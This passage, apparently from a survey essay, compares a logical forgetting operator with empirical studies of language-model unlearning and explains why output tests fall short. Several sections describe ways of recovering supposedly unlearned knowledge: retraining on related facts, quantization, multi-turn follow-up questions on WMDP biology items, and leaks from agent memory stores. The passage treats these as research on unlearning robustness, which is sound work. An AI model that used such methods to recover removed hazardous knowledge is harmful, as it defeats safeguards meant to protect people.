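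That model knows neither p nor ¬p, so it satisfies the first half of the specification and fails the second. The theorem's assumption is about the method rather than the agent, and the theorem still gives the standard that a successful method must meet. This standard is stricter than the scores in the table because it protects each statement without p individually, whereas a model can average 0.70 and still lose the one fact Ana wanted it to keep.

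### Logics with weaker assumptions

In 1988 Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced awareness logic to model real agents, which do not draw every conclusion from what they know. The logic adds to each world a set of sentences that the agent is aware of. The agent knows φ explicitly if Kφ is true and φ is in the set. The set can contain any sentences, so it may include "Ana is Dr Bell's patient" and leave out "Dr Bell is Ana's doctor". The logic can therefore describe the reversal curse, as well as a model that has lost one wording of a fact and kept another.

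Liang and Wáng mention changes in awareness as one way to model forgetting. The agent has a set of sentences it is aware of, and it forgets a sentence when that sentence leaves the set. The set can contain any sentences, which makes the model realistic but also means that removing one sentence implies nothing about any other. The possible worlds stay the same, and the agent still knows the fact in any other wording that remains in the set. To specify forgetting in this logic, a developer would have to list every wording and every consequence of p, and Fg(p) was supposed to make that list unnecessary.

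In *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) add more structure by giving each atom a topic. A compound statement has the combined topics of its atoms. The agent is ignorant whether φ if it does not grasp the topic of φ, or if it considers both φ-worlds and ¬φ-worlds possible. Kubyshkina and Petrolo adapt Robert Stalnaker's example of King William III, who knew that England could avoid a war with France but had no concept of nuclear war. If p is the statement that England can avoid a war with France, and q that it can avoid a nuclear war, then p is logically equivalent to p ∧ (q ∨ ¬q), but William could grasp only p.

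One could model unawareness forgetting in this logic by removing a topic from those the agent grasps. The agent would then be ignorant of every statement on that topic, however complex, so one can work out what the agent forgets, unlike in awareness logic. Kubyshkina and Petrolo also provide complete sets of axioms. They drop the rule that equivalent statements always receive the same treatment, but only for statements on different topics, so the logic doesn't help with paraphrases, which normally have the same topic. It also has an operator for ignorance but none for knowledge. A developer could require that the model not be ignorant of whether Ana lives in Leeds, but a model that was certain she lived in York would meet this requirement. Kubyshkina and Petrolo treat such cases, which they call disbelieving ignorance, in a separate system.

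Liang and Wáng's logic of skills addresses side effects and changes of prompt. Each pair of worlds has a label that lists the skills too weak to tell the two worlds apart. An agent confuses two worlds if all its skills are on that list, and it knows whatever is true in every world that it confuses with the actual one. In their example, the worlds are planets, and the skills are access to a planet's size, its distance from the Sun and whether it has a moon. Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn look beautiful, and the others do not. An agent with access to size and moons confuses Earth only with Mars, so it knows that Earth looks beautiful. If it loses access to moons, it also confuses Earth with Mercury and Venus, so it forgets that Earth looks beautiful and that Earth has a moon. It still knows that Earth is near the Sun.

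Other operators add skills to an agent or let it learn by adopting those of another agent. We could treat written reasoning, or a helpful prompt, as a skill that a user adds to the model. In Liang and Wáng's sense, a fact is knowable if the agent would know it after gaining some set of skills, and forgettable if the agent would stop knowing it after losing some. Their definitions imply that an agent with every skill knows every truth, so all true facts are knowable. Requiring that a forgotten fact not be knowable, so that no prompt can bring it back, therefore makes sense only for a limited list of skills, just as the earlier requirement made sense only for certain prompts. In a variant of the logic, agents have skills to a degree between 0 and 1, but they still either know a fact or don't.

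Modelling forgetting as a loss of skills gives up the preservation theorem, because losing a skill removes whatever depended on it, and there may be no skill whose loss removes p alone. Introspection can also fail, because an agent may confuse world A with B and B with C, but not A with C. The agent is still assumed to know everything that follows from what it knows and to treat equivalent statements alike. Checking what an agent knows after a particular loss of skills is fast, but questions about every possible gain or loss are PSPACE-complete, which probably makes them impractical for large models.

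### Which failures are fatal?

Two of the failed assumptions are fatal because they leave no definite answer to whether a model meets the specification. The condition ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p has no truth value for a language model until someone specifies which prompts count and what level of confidence amounts to knowledge. Without that information, two testers could examine the same model and correctly reach opposite verdicts. Treating prompts as separate agents fixes the first problem and most of the trouble with contradictory answers. Fixing the problem of graded confidence requires replacing the condition itself with a comparison to what the model would believe about a similar stranger.

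Each condition still has a definite meaning without closure and with sensitivity to wording, but the logic loses much of its appeal. A short specification covers every paraphrase and chain of reasoning for an S5 agent, whereas for a language model it covers only the paraphrases and premises that somebody thought to include. The gap is narrower for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which combines facts without writing anything down, than it was for GPT-4, but the same ability makes it more dangerous to leave the premises in place.

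A developer can drop introspection from the specification, or test for it separately, without affecting the other conditions. Side effects do not count against the specification, because it lets a developer identify them as failures of the update. For example, an update intended to remove Ana's doctor fails to do what Fg(p) describes if it also removes her address.

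## If a model no longer answers, has it forgotten?

In the logic, an agent that forgets p keeps no trace of it. Let p be the statement that Ana is Dr Bell's patient. Suppose one agent knows that Ana lives in Leeds and that p is true, and another knows that she lives in Leeds and that p is false. After Fg(p), both know that she lives in Leeds but not whether she is his patient, so their knowledge no longer reveals which of them knew p. People, by contrast, can forget a name and remember it an hour later without anybody mentioning it. Van Ditmarsch, Herzig and colleagues acknowledge in *Introspective Forgetting* that they cannot model gradual forgetting followed by recall for agents whose knowledge is deductively closed.

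Language models are more like people in this respect, because a model may fail to give an answer that its weights still contain. Xu and colleagues use the term "behavioural suppression" for methods that block an output but leave the information potentially recoverable. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts unlearning methods by whether they are meant to remove information or only to suppress it. Gradient ascent and NPO are meant to remove it, while representation misdirection (RMU), which pushes a model's internal activity on the forgotten material towards random values, is meant to suppress it. But the paper also discusses evidence that many removal methods work by suppression.

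### Answers that the weights contain but the model does not give

Models hold knowledge they don't express, even when nobody has tried to make them forget anything. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models roughly 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether an answer was right. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than any score based on the model's output probabilities, by an average of 40%, with a range from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The classifier had been trained on other questions, so the information must have come from the model.

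Asking more questions cannot rule out hidden knowledge of this kind. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi et al., 2026) proves that for any unlearned network, one can build another that gives the same output for every input but also contains all the internal features of the network before unlearning. The extra features don't affect the output because they connect to it with weights of zero. A simpler example is an image classifier with the output for one class deleted. Its accuracy on that class falls to zero, but its hidden layers are unchanged.

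If we define K by a model's answers, the two networks in the proof know the same things and meet the same conditions on p. Further training may change this, because it can change the zero weights. A specification that covers only current answers therefore misses a difference that matters to Ana.

Researchers can also look for the information inside the network with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activity of one layer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a probe may distinguish a class of images even in a network that has never seen it, because the class resembles others the network knows. They therefore compare each layer with the same layer in several retrained networks. A probe score well above those of the retrained networks suggests that information remains, while a score well below them suggests that the method erased more than retraining would.

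Methods that seem successful when judged by a model's outputs often do badly in such comparisons. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, a 2025 study of reversibility in language models, reports that small changes close to a model's output can ruin its test scores while leaving its features intact. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) likewise finds that success at the output does not guarantee features consistent with retraining. In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026), the method that came closest to a retrained image model in accuracy differed most from it in its features on the forget set. Such a difference doesn't prove that a model could use those features to answer a question, so it helps to see what happens when the model learns something else.

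### Learning something unrelated should not bring p back

The forgetting operator yields a definite prediction about later learning. Suppose R relates every world to itself, as in S5, the agent forgets p in world w, and someone then truthfully announces a statement ψ that does not contain p.

1. The agent could not rule out w before the event. Afterwards it is in (w, n) and cannot rule out (w, 1) or (w, 0).
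2. As the proof of the preservation theorem showed, a statement without p has the same truth value at every copy of w. Since ψ is true in (w, n), it is also true in the other two copies.
3. All three copies therefore survive the announcement. The atom p is true in (w, 1) and false in (w, 0), so the agent still does not know whether p.

In symbols, [Fg(p)][!ψ](¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p) is true in every world for every formula ψ that doesn't contain p. The same argument works for further such announcements, because each one either keeps or removes both of any two worlds that differ only on p. Ana's agent could learn her street, her job and the names of all her friends, provided these are separate atoms, and still not know who her doctor is.

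The condition on R is necessary. If an agent wrongly believes that Ana lives outside Leeds and then hears that she lives in Leeds, it ends up "believing" everything, including p, as in the example of Alice and her office door.

The prediction also depends on the vocabulary, as "keep the rest" did. Suppose the clinic that recorded Ana's first test result and whether the repeat test agreed with it forgets the first result. It would recover that result on hearing that the second was positive, because it can express the second result only by referring to the first. Any experiment based on this prediction therefore needs facts that do not bear on one another.

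The operator also doesn't make p hard to relearn, since an announcement of p restores it at once. A model therefore doesn't violate the specification by answering correctly after someone teaches it the forgotten fact.

### Training on some forgotten facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024) ran an experiment in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that closely fits this prediction, although they did not design it with the operator in mind. They count information as removed only if the weights would have been the same, apart from training randomness, had the fact been different. For example, nobody should be able to tell from the weights whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The two agents at the start of this section meet this requirement because they end up with the same knowledge whether or not Ana was a patient.

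Researchers tested for removal using facts that are practically impossible to guess from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They made Llama 3 (8B) unlearn all of them, retrained it on four fifths (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining 157. The retraining questions should contain no information about the test questions, so if accuracy on the test questions rises again, the model must still have held the answers.

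Accuracy did rise, almost to its original level. Deeb and Roger divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the test questions by the original model's, after giving both the same retraining, to account for any general benefit from practising the question format. For facts from the model's original training, this ratio was at least 88% for all three methods they tried, provided that unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. One method was RMU, after which probes find little of the forgotten material. Accuracy on the test questions recovered even when RMU was so strong that accuracy on retained material dropped to 25%.

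The study included two checks on the method. The first used randomly generated birthdays, which no model could already have learned. After retraining on some of them, a model that had never been taught them answered at most 31.2% of the test questions about the rest correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. For the second check, the researchers deliberately built a model with hidden knowledge. They taught it birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought it back to 83%.

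When a model had instead learned the birthdays in a short additional round of training, two of the methods had recovery rates below 35%, though RMU's remained high. Deeb and Roger suspect that such late additions are superficial and easier to reverse. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model invented facts and then apply unlearning to remove them, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for facts from the original training.

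A low recovery rate would not have proved removal either. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, exposing some facts might not bring back the rest. The test also requires independent facts, so it is unsuitable for a skill such as programming. Researchers still use it on newer methods. For example, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the same four-fifths split and scores each method by how much accuracy rises on the remaining fifth.

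### Has training restored only a habit of answering?

Perhaps unlearning teaches a model to avoid a certain kind of answer, and further training merely restores the habit of giving it. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found good evidence for this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They made a model forget ten of TOFU's fictitious authors, then trained it on one of two sets of questions. The first set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where a named author was born. The second contained questions that asked for the full names of entirely different authors. Training on the second set brought back far more of the forgotten names. In one comparison, training on the first set brought back none.

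Language models recover forgotten answers in nearly the opposite way from what the logic predicts. An S5 agent that learns where a named author was born can then answer who was born in that city, but learning the names of other authors doesn't help it. A language model may be unable to make the same inference because of the reversal curse, and its answers depend more on the form of the question. Yoon, Hong and colleagues measured how strongly unlearning had suppressed each part of the answer and found that it acted mostly on the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" and less on the name itself. After training on the phrase with other authors' names, the model could again produce the forgotten names.

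So the objection is largely right about how the answers return, but it does not help a developer who claims to have removed them. A habit of answering cannot supply the right name, so if training on other authors is enough to produce it, the name was in the weights throughout and the unlearning did not do what Fg(p) describes. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues paraphrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the method suppressed names and phrases about equally, and with enough unlearning the names did not return. This is better forgetting in practice, although a different kind of training might still bring the names back.

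### Comparisons with models that never saw the data

Another objection is that further training may teach the model the fact again, directly or through other facts that imply it. One can test this by giving the same training to a model that never had the fact.

In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) did this for knowledge-graph embeddings, small models that represent each person or thing as a list of numbers and use these to rank possible facts. The facts help predict one another, so even a model retrained without the deleted facts partly recovers them as it learns new ones. Fazel and colleagues therefore count only the recovery beyond the retrained model's. In one test, a model treated with a recent unlearning method ranked the deleted facts nearly as low as the retrained model did. After ordinary further training, its recovery exceeded the retrained model's by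 about as much as the method had removed.

They trace this to side effects. To delete a fact about someone, the method changes the numbers that represent that person, which also damages other, true facts about them. Later training repairs the damage by moving the numbers back, which also restores the deleted fact. Fg(p) avoids this because it leaves everything except p unchanged, so there is no damage to repair.

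Recovery figures can be badly misleading without this kind of comparison. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applied a recovery method to image classifiers that had never seen one of their ten classes. They appeared to recover it, with 12% to 54% accuracy depending on which class it was. In *UNO* (2025), unlearned image generators regained less than a retrained one on handwritten digits but more on celebrity faces.

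On small benchmarks, unlearned language models can be compared directly with models retrained without the forgotten data. Yoon, Hong and colleagues, cited by Fazel and colleagues, found that a model retrained without data about the fictitious authors regains none of the facts about them from unrelated training. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested relearning by training models on the forgotten facts again. The retrained model was the most resistant to relearning, while models that had undergone gradient ascent or NPO recovered the facts rapidly. Since all the models received the same relearning data, the difference suggests that the unlearned models started with an advantage.

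In *Deep Ignorance*, the closest comparison on a larger scale, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out text related to hazardous biology. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not change these models' scores on the subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal activity on a topic. The models trained without the material thus behave as the logic requires of an agent that has forgotten. They could also still use hazardous information when a prompt supplied it, as an S5 agent would after an announcement of p.

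How quickly a model learns something is weaker evidence. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of about a billion parameters without the most medical fifth of their text. These models needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles to predict such articles as well as a model trained on everything. Someone who saw an unlearned model improve that fast might wrongly conclude that it had kept its medical knowledge. Predicting medical prose probably depends a good deal on style and vocabulary, which a model can pick up quickly, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked about particular facts.

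Slow learning can also be misleading. Glarou and Jaggi also actively suppressed medical knowledge in some models throughout their original training. These models needed about 20 times as many tokens, so they were harder to teach than a model that had merely not seen the documents. This resistance may be valuable for safety, but neither Fg(p) nor the retraining standard requires it.

### Changes that teach the model nothing

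Some recoveries involve no training, so they can't have taught the model the fact again. Companies often compress a model by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. Rounding adds no information about Ana, so if the model can name her doctor again afterwards, the weights must have contained the name before.

Zhang and colleagues first reported that compressing a model can bring back knowledge it had unlearned, according to *KUDA* (2026). *QUAIL* (2026) explains that compression rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values. If unlearning changes a weight by much less than the distance between two of these values, the old and new weights will usually round to the same one. If this happens throughout the network, compression restores the original model. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that even a strong unlearning update changes each weight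 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by around a millionth, whereas the steps in a common 4-bit scheme are more than 800 times as large. In its tests, forgotten knowledge returned with every gradient-based method, although the measured gaps were only 0.06 to 0.07.

Other methods withstand rounding better. *KUDA*'s own method showed no consistent recovery of forgotten knowledge. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that after 4-bit rounding, a score for knowledge of the forget set rose by 9.4 points on news articles and fell by 5.4 on books. But withstanding rounding is weak evidence that knowledge has been removed. A method can do so by making larger changes to fewer weights, and a lower score may only mean that rounding has damaged the model in general.

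Conversation is another test that needs no training. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, gave unlearned models the multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP and then followed up on their answers. In one version, they asked the model to reconsider without saying whether it was right. In another, they told it when it was wrong and removed the wrong option. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

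| Model and method | First answer | After reconsidering | After removal of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure guessing | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Llama, NPO | 25 | 48 | 70 |
| Llama, RMU | 27 | 27 | 54 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25 | 25 | 69 |

The scores in the last column are inflated, because removing a wrong option helps even a model that knows nothing. Such a model guesses a quarter of the answers correctly at first, then a third of the remaining three quarters, for a total of 50%. Asking a model to reconsider gives no such help, so its results are better evidence. Llama's accuracy after NPO nearly doubled with this request, whereas the original Llama's fell slightly, from 67% to 66%. Even an earlier conversation on an unrelated subject, in a different question format, partly restored the Llama models' accuracy.

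RMU did much better, but Pan and Wang doubt that it erased the knowledge. When they told the Llama model that its answer was wrong but left that answer among the options, it chose a different one only 18% of the time. A model that repeats its answer regardless of what the user says will score well on any test that relies on a change of answer.

A tester who only asks a model to reconsider its answers can easily conclude, wrongly, that the knowledge is gone. After NPO, Zephyr changed only about 1% of its answers when asked to reconsider, and its accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. But once its wrong answers were no longer available, it scored 69%, well above the 50% it could have reached by guessing.

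## What can the logic still specify for a trained model?

No set of questions can show that a model's weights contain no trace of Ana's doctor. A developer can still make the weaker promise that, under stated conditions, the model won't reveal who her doctor is and will keep what she wants it to keep. Nobody appears to have tested an unlearning method against the theorems about Fg(p), but they suggest which checks such a promise should include.

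### Five choices to make in advance

Let p again be the statement that Ana is Dr Bell's patient. Before the model unlearns it, Ana and the developer would have to agree on five things:

1. A finite vocabulary. Besides p, they might choose q (Ana lives in Leeds), r (Ana is in Dr Bell's appointment book) and t (everyone in the book is his patient).
2. A protocol for questioning the model. It fixes the wordings, languages and instructions, whether the model may reason in writing, and how many answers the tester samples.
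3. A confidence threshold. The model's confidence in p might have to come within five percentage points of its confidence in the same claim about similar people it knows nothing about.
4. A bound on the number of inference steps from the facts the model retains to p.
5. A list of statements to preserve. Here it contains q and t but not r, because r and t together imply p.

The threshold affects how many times each question must be sampled. If the model names Dr Bell in about a quarter of its answers, 400 samples will put the measured rate within about four percentage points of the true rate 95% of the time, so a five-point margin needs roughly 400 samples per question.

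An S5 agent draws every conclusion at once, so it needs no bound on inference steps, but for a language model the tester has to choose one. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano can recover it in a single step, because it retains the facts that Mount Fuji has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. A bound of five steps would cover what GPT-6 Astra can usually manage without writing anything down. The tester would look for chains of up to that length that lead to the forgotten fact and could require, as Wang and colleagues do, that each contain at least one fact below a confidence threshold.

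The finite vocabulary keeps the list of statements manageable. Any statement about plain facts is equivalent to a set of clauses, and an agent with deductive closure knows the statement exactly when it knows all of them. Ten atoms besides p allow 3^10 − 1 = 59,048 clauses, since each atom can appear as it is, negated, or not at all. Only 200 of these contain one or two atoms, so a tester could check them all. Since language models lack closure, any longer statement that matters to Ana has to go on the list separately.

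### From theorems to tests

After Fg(p) the agent knows neither p nor ¬p, so the tester has to check whether the model's confidence in p is too low as well as too high. Suppose a question offers four Leeds doctors, and the model picks Dr Bell a quarter of the time for people it has never encountered. A model that never picks him for Ana fails, because anyone who compared its answers for her and her neighbours could tell that the developer had changed something.

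To check whether the preservation theorem holds for the model, the tester compares its answers before and after unlearning on statements that do not contain p, including some questions that it could not answer before unlearning.

Forgetting p twice has the same effect as forgetting it once, so a second run of an unlearning procedure should change nothing. The order in which an agent forgets two atoms doesn't matter either, so a tester can run two requests in opposite orders on two copies of the model and compare the results. Delgrande (2015), in *Towards a Knowledge Level Analysis of Forgetting*, also proves that forgetting several symbols together gives the same result as forgetting them one at a time. ToolDelete, a method from Xu and colleagues that removes a model's learned ability to use particular tools, roughly meets this last condition, since deleting tools in sequence worked nearly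 as well as deleting them together. In one experiment, deleting a fifth of the tools cut the score on tasks that needed them from 75.7 to 28.7 and left the score for the other tools at about 73.

Retraining would pass the tests of repetition and order, since removing a letter twice leaves the same training data as removing it once, and the order in which two letters are removed makes no difference to the data that remain. A method that tries to imitate retraining should therefore pass them too. Training is partly random, so the tester has to compare averages over several runs. A procedure that changes nothing also passes, so these tests are useful only alongside the others.

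The table shows invented figures for one model, as percentages of its answers.

| Test | Required | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks Dr Bell as Ana's doctor from four options | 20–30 | 97 | 26 | Pass |
| Agrees that Dr Bell is not Ana's doctor | 70–80 | 2 | 76 | Pass |
| Picks Dr Bell after first saying who is in his appointment book | 20–30 | 98 | 83 | Fail |
| Says that Ana lives in Leeds | 91–100 | 96 | 94 | Pass |
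| Says that everyone in the book is a patient | 88–98 | 93 | 92 | Pass |
| Picks the right doctor for a neighbour it knows nothing about | 20–30 | 25 | 27 | Pass |
| Picks Dr Bell as Ana's doctor after a second run | 21–31 | n/a | 3 | Fail |
| Picks Dr Bell as Ana's doctor after two requests, in each order | At most 5 apart | n/a | 26 and 28 | Pass |

A benchmark with only the first question would show complete success. The appointment book exposes Ana because the model still knows r and t. The developer should add r to the forget set, since more training on p alone would not remove r. The failure after a second run comes from the method, which evidently keeps lowering the answer's probability for as long as it runs. The 26% after the first run therefore depended on when the developer stopped.

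### What a pass leaves open

Passing every test would support a claim only about the questions and conditions tested, at the time of the test. Xu and colleagues propose two rules that make such claims harder to overstate. A missing test leaves the claim unsupported, and a developer may not turn a failure into a pass by leaving out the component that failed. They also suggest reporting what share of the known routes to the target passed, but warn that this depends on how one divides the routes. If three of four routes pass, the share is 75%, but splitting one of the passing routes into five raises it to 87.5% without any change to the model.

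A developer who knew the list of statements could train the model to do well on just those. To prevent this, the tester can draw statements at random from everything the vocabulary can express. If 59 random statements all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of all expressible statements would fail. Random sampling may miss a particular statement, so the tester should always check Ana's address as well.

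None of these tests would show that the name is gone from the weights. The tester could also train the model on unrelated facts and test it again, but even that can miss well-hidden knowledge. Even if the model passes, the letter may still influence its style, and only the retraining standard covers that influence.

### The cost of computing forgetting

Listing every world soon becomes impractical as the number of forgotten atoms grows. Forgetting k atoms turns each world into 2^k copies with the two-copy version of the operator and 3^k with the three-copy version. For 20 atoms, the first version makes 1,048,576 copies of each world and the second makes about 3.5 billion. Merging copies that agree on all atoms reduces the 3.5 billion to 1,048,576 but no further, because the agent has to consider every combination of truth values for the 20 forgotten atoms.

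A formula can describe all these worlds without listing them. Su, Sattar and colleagues (2009), in *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge*, represent knowledge by a set of background statements and a list of the atoms each agent can observe. They applied this to a puzzle in which children work out whether their own foreheads are muddy. Even with the fewest children they tried, there were too many worlds to list. The compact description saves space, but checking a statement against it is PSPACE-hard in general, which probably rules out any fast method. With the full list of worlds, checking is fast.

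Removing an atom from a formula can also take a lot of computation. Boole's method makes two copies of the formula for each atom. To remove an atom p, resolution rewrites the formula as clauses, joins each clause containing p to each clause containing ¬p, drops p and ¬p from the results, and deletes the original clauses that contained either. Ten clauses of each type could produce 100 new ones. Delgrande notes that the growth is at most quadratic for one atom, but it can compound over many.

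Eiter and Kern-Isberner explain why a general shortcut is unlikely. Forgetting every atom in a formula leaves either "true" or "false", depending on whether the formula was consistent. If the intermediate results always stayed small, this would be a fast test of consistency, which can exist only if P = NP. *Propositional Independence* (2011) similarly concludes that, under standard assumptions, no method can always compute the result explicitly in polynomial space.

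For richer kinds of knowledge, the result may be far larger or have no finite form.

| What the agent's knowledge includes | Is there always a finite result? | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | Yes | Can grow exponentially |
| One S5 agent's knowledge | Yes | Possibly double exponential size |
| Several agents' knowledge in K, D, T, K45, KD45 or S5 | Yes | Non-elementary with the method of Fang and colleagues |
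| Knowledge in K4 or S4 | No | n/a |
| Facts in description logics, which define the terms of many knowledge graphs | No | Smallest result can be triple exponential |
| Facts in first-order logic | No | n/a |

Non-elementary growth eventually exceeds any fixed tower of exponentials. In Fang and colleagues' S4 example, forgetting two atoms leaves an endless series of statements about a third, r: the agent considers possible a world where r is true, from there a world where r is false, from there one where r is true again, and so on.

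A tester can avoid most of this computation by checking individual statements instead of working out everything the model should know after forgetting. If a statement contains none of the forgotten atoms, the model should know it afterwards if and only if it knew it before. If a plain statement contains j of the forgotten atoms, the model should know it afterwards if and only if it previously knew all 2^j versions made by replacing each of those atoms with "true" or "false". The number of checks depends only on how many forgotten atoms the statement contains, so a statement with two of them needs four checks even if the request covers 20.

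### Stores with a separate entry for each fact

The operator fits best where a system stores each fact as a separate entry, as a knowledge graph does, because the entries supply the vocabulary. Suppose a store contains two entries about Ana: r → p (if she is in the appointment book, she is a patient) and p → q (if she is a patient, she lives in Leeds). Forgetting p by deleting both entries would also lose r → q, which does not mention p. Resolution avoids this loss by adding r → q before deleting them.

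The new store then implies exactly the plain statements an agent would know after Fg(p). No entry now mentions p, so the store implies a statement only if it implies both the version with p true and the version with p false. Those versions do not mention p, so the new store implies them exactly when the old one did. This is the condition the axioms gave for Fg(p).

Deletion goes wrong if a system treats whatever it cannot derive as false. In an example from Eiter and Kern-Isberner, a program of this kind contains only the fact that Sam is a student. If someone deletes that fact, the program derives that Sam is not a student. Deleting Ana from a list of Dr Bell's patients would likewise change the answer about her from "yes" to "no", which fails the check on ¬p.

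A retrieval system looks up relevant entries in a store and adds them to a language model's prompt. The model may have learned the same facts in training, so deleting an entry from the store may not stop the system from answering. Xu and colleagues call this "split forgetting". In the logic, the store and the model are two agents, and both must undergo Fg(p).

Limited Memory Language Models reduce the problem because they are trained to look facts up instead of memorising them. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) deleted facts from 13 databases, along with every known alias, and questioned a model with and without database access. In 12,228 tests without access, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time. With access, it still gave that answer in 0.7% to 13.6% of cases, depending on the database, because it retrieved similar entries.

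The highest figure came from databases where Raeesi and Roed had added near-paraphrases. After they deleted the capital of the United States, for instance, another entry still gave Washington, D.C. as its seat of government. The model had answered only about a third of the questions on these databases correctly before deletion, so it kept roughly two fifths of its accuracy. Agreeing on a vocabulary in advance would have settled whether "capital" and "seat of government" express one fact or two.

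### Agents with memory

AI agents that remember past conversations often store the same fact in several forms. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) describes how a private fact can pass from a conversation into a summary, a search index and a user profile. Xu and colleagues therefore want removal to cover the entries that contain the target, everything the system derived from them, and anything that could restore them, such as a backup. They call this set a closure. It resembles deductive closure, but it includes items produced by copying and summarising as well as by inference.

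In one audit, researchers planted invented secrets in 50 long chat histories. After they deleted only the original messages, an agent based on Gemma 3 still leaked secrets from its summaries at a rate of 0.20. Rewriting the summaries reduced this to 0.11, and purging every copy reduced it to zero. In another study, researchers removed medical items from an agent's memory and updated its weights. Searches of the memory no longer found the items, but the model still answered 73% of the questions about them correctly. Some of those answers may have come from general medical knowledge, which a retrained model would also have.

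Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, test something close to the whole specification. Their benchmark, BEMULA, has 50 long invented conversations containing 135 requests to forget something. Each conversation has a twin without the requests, which shows whether a system had stored the fact in the first place. To pass a typical request, a system must:

- say that the information is unavailable, which resembles knowing that one does not know;
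- withstand five kinds of indirect or adversarial question;
- learn a new fact of the same type;
- still answer questions about three unrelated facts.

Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems, as well as language models that received the whole conversation. None passed more than two of the 135 requests. Such a strict rule makes low scores likely, since ten independent checks that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed only 11% of the time. But scores on individual questions were also low. The best forgetting score was 53.6%, from a DeepSeek model given the whole conversation. That model correctly answered only 46.0% of the questions about unrelated facts, mostly because it responded that it didn't have that information either.

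The failures had different causes. One system had no way to delete anything, so it stored the request to forget as one more message. LangMem, which can delete memories, scored 37.9% for forgetting with GPT-5.6-Luna but only 20.0% for keeping unrelated facts. For example, it deleted a user's street address that nobody had asked it to forget. With the DeepSeek model, it scored 40.6% for forgetting and 74.0% for keeping unrelated facts. These systems keep their memories outside the weights, where a developer can inspect them, but mostly as messages, summaries and notes that mix several facts. A developer could apply Fg(p) to such a memory only if each fact had its own entry and the system recorded every copy it made.

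An agent that passed all these tests could still search the web and find out who Ana's doctor is. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* counts recovery through a tool as a failure of unlearning. Fg(p) doesn't rule out such recovery, because a search result amounts to an announcement of p. To prevent such searches, the specification has to restrict the agent's tools as well as its knowledge.
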